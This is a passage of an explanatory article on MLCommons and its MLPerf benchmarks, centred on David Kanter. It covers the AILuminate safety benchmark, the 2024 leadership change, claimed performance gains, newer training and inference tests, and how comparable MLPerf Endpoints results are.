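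The group published a trial version in April 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) divided hazards into 13 categories and wrote tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. They produced 43,090 prompts by filling in sentence templates. The imagined user was always an adult talking in English to a general-purpose assistant, but could be typical, malicious or vulnerable.

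There were too many answers to read by hand, so Llama Guard, an AI model from Meta, labeled each one safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers then determined a grade on a five-point scale, mostly by comparison with other available models.

This kind of measurement is much less reliable than time to train, because answers can be misjudged and a chat system can score well if the prompts are too easy. Vidgen and colleagues themselves warned readers not to use version 0.5 to assess the safety of real systems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how they collected a list of problems that could give people "a false sense of safety", along with any fixes they had.

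Kanter has said little on the record about measuring safety. In 2021 he called a benchmark a barometer of progress and said it did not have to point exactly north: "if it's off by 5-6 degrees, it's fine". He was probably right about speed, which was his subject, but the idea applies poorly to safety, where the most important failures can be so rare that a small measurement error hides them. In his June 2024 message he wrote about safety only in connection with cars, although Mattson and Weiss both featured the chat-system work prominently in theirs.

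The finished benchmark, AILuminate, came out late in 2024, after Kanter had left the director's post. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it in eight teams with volunteer leads, and the working group made the design decisions by consensus. MLCommons' home page now lists further AILuminate work on jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards), AI agents, and systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

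### The handover of 26 June 2024

Mattson, Weiss and Kanter each wrote to the MLCommons mailing lists on the day of the change. Mattson explained that the organization had grown from one speed benchmark to a family of them, then expanded into data, medicine and safety, and that its leadership had to change so that every effort had full support. Weiss would become interim executive director. Kanter, who had "helped build MLCommons from the ground up", would become head of MLPerf and report to the board rather than to Weiss. In its public announcement, MLCommons gave the same reasons but did not say whom Kanter would report to.

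Weiss wrote that she would concentrate on the newer areas and deliver version 1.0 of the safety benchmark that year. Kanter wrote that he was excited to focus on MLPerf and listed PCs, cars, networking and storage as areas for growth.

None of them said who had proposed the change. MLCommons's finances may explain the timing. Spending nearly tripled in 2024. Sponsorship brought in $4.43 million, more than the $3.11 million from membership dues, and Mattson's message mentioned industry sponsors for only one project, the safety benchmark. The tax return does not break sponsorship down by project, but if most of it went to safety, it made sense to choose a director from the safety team. There is little sign that Kanter lost standing, and MLCommons paid his firm slightly more in 2024 than in 2023. Credo AI and AI Alliance's *Leadership* both now list Weiss as executive director, without the "interim".

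### "More than 50 times"

In his message Kanter also wrote that MLCommons had "helped drive the industry to deliver >50X performance gains since our inception", a much faster pace than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If speed rose at that rate, it would increase about 8-fold in six years, or just under 7-fold between MLPerf's first results in December 2018 and the message. Kanter did not name the test or the systems behind his figure.

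It is plausible for the fastest system of any size. Google reported that by December 2020 the best time for training ResNet, the image-recognition model, had improved more than 13-fold. If Kanter meant the same test, getting from 13 to 50 would take a further 3.8-fold improvement in three and a half years. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give 3.4-fold over the same period. Most of the lead over Moore's law would then date from the first two years.

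Kanter's slides from 2021 help explain those years. On single machines with unchanged hardware, new software alone made training up to 2.1 times faster. Over the same period of less than two years, the largest systems came to use between 4 and 64 times as much parallelism, depending on the test. According to the slides, efficiency drops as systems grow, so speed rose by less than parallelism did. But the added parallelism is easily enough to account for most of the 13-fold gain.

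SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia In The Hot Seat?* found gains of up to 8 times in three and a half years, while doubling every two years would have given 3.4 times. The main chip makers had released only one new hardware generation in that time, so SemiAnalysis credited most of the gain to software. But it counted the software that lets many chips work together, so bigger systems may also explain part of the gain. Systems certainly kept growing, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* mentions past entries with more than 10,000 GPUs.

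Chips that improved at the rate of Moore's law would account for roughly a factor of 7 in the 50-fold gain, and software gains up to 2020 for a factor of 2. Multiplied together, these make 14, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for later software, chips that improved faster than Moore's law, and buying more chips. The published figures do not separate these three. Few tests allow a six-year comparison because MLPerf replaced many of them, dropping translation and Go and adding large language models. Kanter's number is believable for the biggest installations that companies were willing to build, but Moore's law describes a single chip, and his slides had warned against comparing performance per chip between systems of 8 processors and systems of 4,000.

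## Head of MLPerf since June 2024

Kanter was still head of MLPerf in 2026. Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (May 2026) gives him this title and calls him a cofounder of MLCommons. TheCUBE introduced him the same way. Rebecca Weiss is the executive director of MLCommons.

When he left that post in 2024, Kanter named PCs and phones, cars, storage, networking and the interfaces through which programs use AI models as areas for growth. MLCommons now lists a benchmark for each except networking. The phone benchmark dates from 2020, and MLPerf Storage was in use by November 2024, when Nutanix published an article about it. MLPerf Client, which runs on PCs, came out in December 2024, MLPerf Automotive in August 2025, and MLPerf Endpoints, which covers the interfaces, in March 2026. Networking affects results on large machines, whose chips constantly exchange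 data, but a training time does not show how much of it was spent moving data over the network.

Volunteers from member companies still write the tests. In an April 2026 post, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, Kanter thanked engineers from Nvidia and Krai for a video-generation test and engineers from Dell and AMD for a test based on the object-detection model YOLO.

### From image recognition to agents

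Recommendation is the only task that remains of the seven in the first training round in 2018. The November 2026 round, Training v6.1, had five tests based on language models, one on an image generator and one on a recommendation model, according to Nvidia (2026).

One of the five was new and timed reinforcement-learning post-training, which AI companies use to improve the problem-solving of a model that has already learned from text. Software scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The MLPerf test uses GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. In its standard form, GRPO gives each answer a weight of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is the answer's score and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and two of four are right, each right answer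 gets a weight of 1. If only one is right, it gets 1.73, so the model learns more from a rare success.

Writing all those answers is inference, so the time to train now depends on how fast a system both runs and adjusts the model. The same was true of the old Go test, because the program learned from games it played against itself. Nvidia completed the new test in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 of its Vera Rubin GPUs.

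The inference tests changed just as much. The September 2025 round added a reasoning model, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* lists five new workloads in the April 2026 round, v6.0, including video generation and a model that handles both images and text.

Inference v6.1, released on 16 September 2026, added a test of retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind many tools that answer questions from an organization's own documents. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), one model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search program finds passages with similar numbers, another model re-ranks them, and a language model writes an answer from the best ones. The test times this whole process, whereas MLPerf's other inference tests time a single model. If searching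 and ranking take one second and writing takes two, a chip that doubles the writing speed shortens the wait by only a third.

The same round added a test of a coding agent running on a small local machine. A coding agent is a model that works through a programming task in many steps. The test measures accuracy and speed separately. The organizers also began to allow speculative decoding in two interactive tests. In speculative decoding, the system guesses the next several tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) and then checks them all in one pass.

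The sizes of the competing systems make many of the results hard to compare. These are Nvidia's figures for training DeepSeek-V3, a large language model:

| Round | System | Time to train | GPUs × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8,192 GB300 GPUs | 2.02 minutes | 16,548 |
| November 2026 | 1,024 GB300 GPUs | 8.03 minutes | 8,223 |
| November 2026 | 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs | 4.14 minutes | 4,239 |

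The June system, which Nvidia listed among its records, had eight times as many GB300s as the November one but was only four times as fast. Each GPU therefore did about half as much work, though software improvements between the rounds may explain some of the difference. The two November results offer a much better comparison of the chips because they used the same number of GPUs. Nvidia set the fastest time of that round with 10,240 GB300s.

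Inference results have the same problem. StorageReview reported that in v6.0, Nvidia ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GPUs at 2.49 million tokens a second in the offline scenario and 1.56 million in the server scenario. The Decoder noted that AMD entered nothing of that size. In v6.1, AMD took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in both scenarios, but according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), it used 512 GPUs to Nvidia's 288. The result showed that AMD could build and run a large cluster, but not that its chip was faster.

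### MLPerf Endpoints

Most companies use AI models over a network. Their software sends a request to an address, called an endpoint, and receives the answer. Kanter presented MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark for this arrangement, at Nvidia's GTC conference on 19 March 2026. He told Nutanix that MLCommons had developed it in nine months with more than 35 industry partners. AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia submitted results for the demonstration version, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*. The first results for version 1.0 appeared on 9 November.

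In the older inference test, the load generator and the software serving the model ran as a single process on one system. Endpoints separates them (MLCommons, 2026). The load generator sends requests over a standard web connection and needs only the server's address, so it can measure a rented cloud service as well as a company's own machines.

Endpoints also applies the load differently. In the older server scenario, queries arrived at random moments. Endpoints instead keeps a chosen number of requests in progress at once, takes its measurements, then repeats the run with a different number. Each run records:

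- throughput, the tokens per second for all users together
- interactivity, the tokens per second for each user
- the wait for the first token
- the time until the whole response has arrived

A system that handles more users at once usually produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Submitters have to measure at least seven points, which MLCommons plots as a Pareto curve. The curve shows the highest throughput a system reached at each level of interactivity.

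MLCommons draws the curve as a staircase. Suppose a system gives 10 users 100 tokens a second each and 100 users 40 each. A straight line between those points would show 55 users getting 70 tokens a second each, but the system might run out of memory at 50 users and slow down sharply. A buyer who needs 70 tokens a second can rely only on the result for 10 users when reading the staircase. Kanter told Nutanix that smooth lines could misrepresent performance by 20% to 30%.

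Version 1.0 tests agents on coding and on business workflows. In the agent sessions that Nvidia (2026) analyzed, the median amount of text the model had to take into account grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Much of this text repeats from one step to the next, so fast systems store their work on the repeated part and reuse it. In 2019 MLPerf wrote a test to catch systems that stored answers. Reusing work on a shared beginning is different because the system still has to produce each new answer, and real services do it too.

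During the speed runs, the benchmark checks the agent's tool calls (its instructions to other software) against reference values. A separate set of programming problems tests whether the model can complete whole tasks. A system could pass the first check and still do badly on long tasks, so buyers need both results.

Nvidia advertised a more than tenfold improvement in throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, a large open model. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives the details:

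| Measurement on Kimi K3 | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Throughput, tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Interactivity, tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time within which 90% of first tokens arrived | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio in the last row is about 11, so Nvidia's arithmetic is right. But the comparison requires only that each user get at least 50 tokens a second, and it leaves out the wait for the first token, which was twice as long on Vera Rubin. The staircase also understates the GB300's capacity, because its measured point is comfortably above 50 and it could probably have served more than 48 requests before falling to that speed. Vera Rubin would almost certainly still win, but by a somewhat smaller factor.

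MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin one, which Nvidia labeled provisional. Endpoints accepts results at any time instead of in two rounds a year, and companies can evidently publicize them before the review is over. In the older tests, competitors reviewed the results before they were published. Reviewing results before publication matters most for numbers in product announcements, since few readers will check later whether they passed review.

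### Current, comparable, comprehensive, contextualized

Kanter told theCUBE that a benchmark should be current, comparable, comprehensive and contextualized. He said it should be current because leading AI laboratories add a capability about every two weeks. MLPerf "was started by hardware folks," he said, and now had to move at the speed of software. Comparability goes back to MLPerf's original purpose of giving every seller the same test. By comprehensive, he meant that a benchmark should cover all the options a buyer will consider and compare them in economic terms. Contextualized means explaining the results to people who do not specialize in computer infrastructure, because they now make many of the decisions.

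The more often MLPerf changes models to stay current, the fewer long-term comparisons it can offer. Results for Kimi K3, for example, cannot extend a series that began with DeepSeek-R1. Agreement among competitors also takes time, and Kanter conceded that consensus "is deliberate. It's slow." *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced an open-source benchmark for coding agents, which SemiAnalysis released on 24 August 2026, three weeks before MLPerf's first agent test. A small team can publish whenever it likes, but MLPerf has the advantage that competing vendors have agreed to the rules and check one another's results. That probably justifies a few weeks' delay but would not justify a year's.

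Kanter has also moved away from judging hardware by itself. He compared inference to salt, which people add to almost everything but seldom eat alone, and expected AI to become part of most ordinary business software. He said the important measure is how fast a system gets to the right answer. For example, if someone asks for the best South Indian restaurant in Manhattan, an accurate system can name three places, while a less accurate one has to list ten and leave the user to read the reviews. The second system may waste the user's time even if it produces its list sooner. The retrieval test applies part of this idea by timing everything between the question and the answer.

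MLPerf still lacks a way to compare systems in economic terms. When an audience member at GTC pressed Kanter on the total cost of owning a system, he answered that it depends on factors such as the data center's location and the local price of power, which are hard to standardize. MLCommons has asked the industry for advice. Digital Matters noted that the Inference v6.1 announcement contained no price or energy figures, so any "cost per token" comes from a vendor.

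In an April 2025 interview with Nutanix, Kanter said he expected data centers to go from 1% of world electricity demand to 2% "in the years to come", and that the industry might have to double their footprint. Companies have traditionally built data centers near good fiber-optic connections, but the places with the most spare power may be elsewhere. Many data centers from the 1990s and 2000s cannot run AI systems. He took comfort in new ones being much more efficient, and mentioned a technique his colleagues at MLCommons had found that was about 25% more efficient with no loss of speed or quality.

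Efficiency alone may not hold down total electricity use. Nutanix's 2026 article cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that large companies' token use will grow a thousandfold by 2027. If it did, and every company replaced its GB300s with machines 11 times as efficient, the electricity for that work would still rise about 90-fold. The forecast may well be too high, but even far slower growth would exceed the efficiency gains Kanter described. Endpoints does report power alongside speed. Nvidia describes its figures as provisioned power, the supply set aside for a system, which can be more than the system uses.

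### Participation, cost and tuning

Few companies submit to every test. Nvidia's platform was the only one with results on all seven training tests in November 2026, and 80% of the closed-division entries ran on its hardware, according to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's website. Google (2026) published ten results in that round, some on its own TPU chips and some on Nvidia GPUs. Google had been absent from that April's inference round, as taekim reported in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

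A record 30 organizations submitted inference results in September 2026, according to Digital Matters. The total is a poor measure of the variety of chips, because many submitters are server makers and cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips. Entry is voluntary, and a chip maker that expects to lose gains nothing by entering.

Kanter's answer relies on customers, who can put pressure on vendors. He told Nutanix that an executive at a large American bank had said "no vendor steps in my door without having MLPerf numbers." But a vendor can satisfy that demand with results from a single test. A buyer would do better to ask for results from the test closest to the intended use, and to ask why if there are none.

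Entering is also expensive, because a company needs the machines and engineers to adapt the software to them. Kanter (2026), in *MLPerf Endpoints Session at GTC on March 19th at noon*, promised a benchmark that would be "radically easier to use" and would let companies publish in time for a conference or product launch. MLCommons adds that submitters can start with a basic curve and fill in more points later. This should reduce the setup work, but submitters may choose different settings for every point on the curve, so a company that wants to win must tune at least seven configurations. Small organizations such as Krai and the University of Florida did enter the November training round, in which the largest entries used 10,240 GPUs.

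Software tuning can change a result as much as a new chip does. In Inference v6.0, Nvidia reported speeds up to 2.7 times higher on the same GPUs after six months of software work. Digital Matters warned that a customer's machine will run on stock settings unless someone tunes it similarly. Kanter treats such gains as real improvements that buyers should hear about, and rolling results would let buyers see them within weeks. He is right when the vendor releases the software and it speeds up the customer's own models. MLPerf publishes submitters' code, which helps, but a customer with a different model may get a much smaller speedup.

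Endpoints makes this problem slightly worse. MLCommons suggests that buyers use one part of the curve for busy days and another for quiet nights. But each point can have its own settings, so the curve may describe several differently configured systems. To get both results, an operator would then have to reconfigure the machines every evening.
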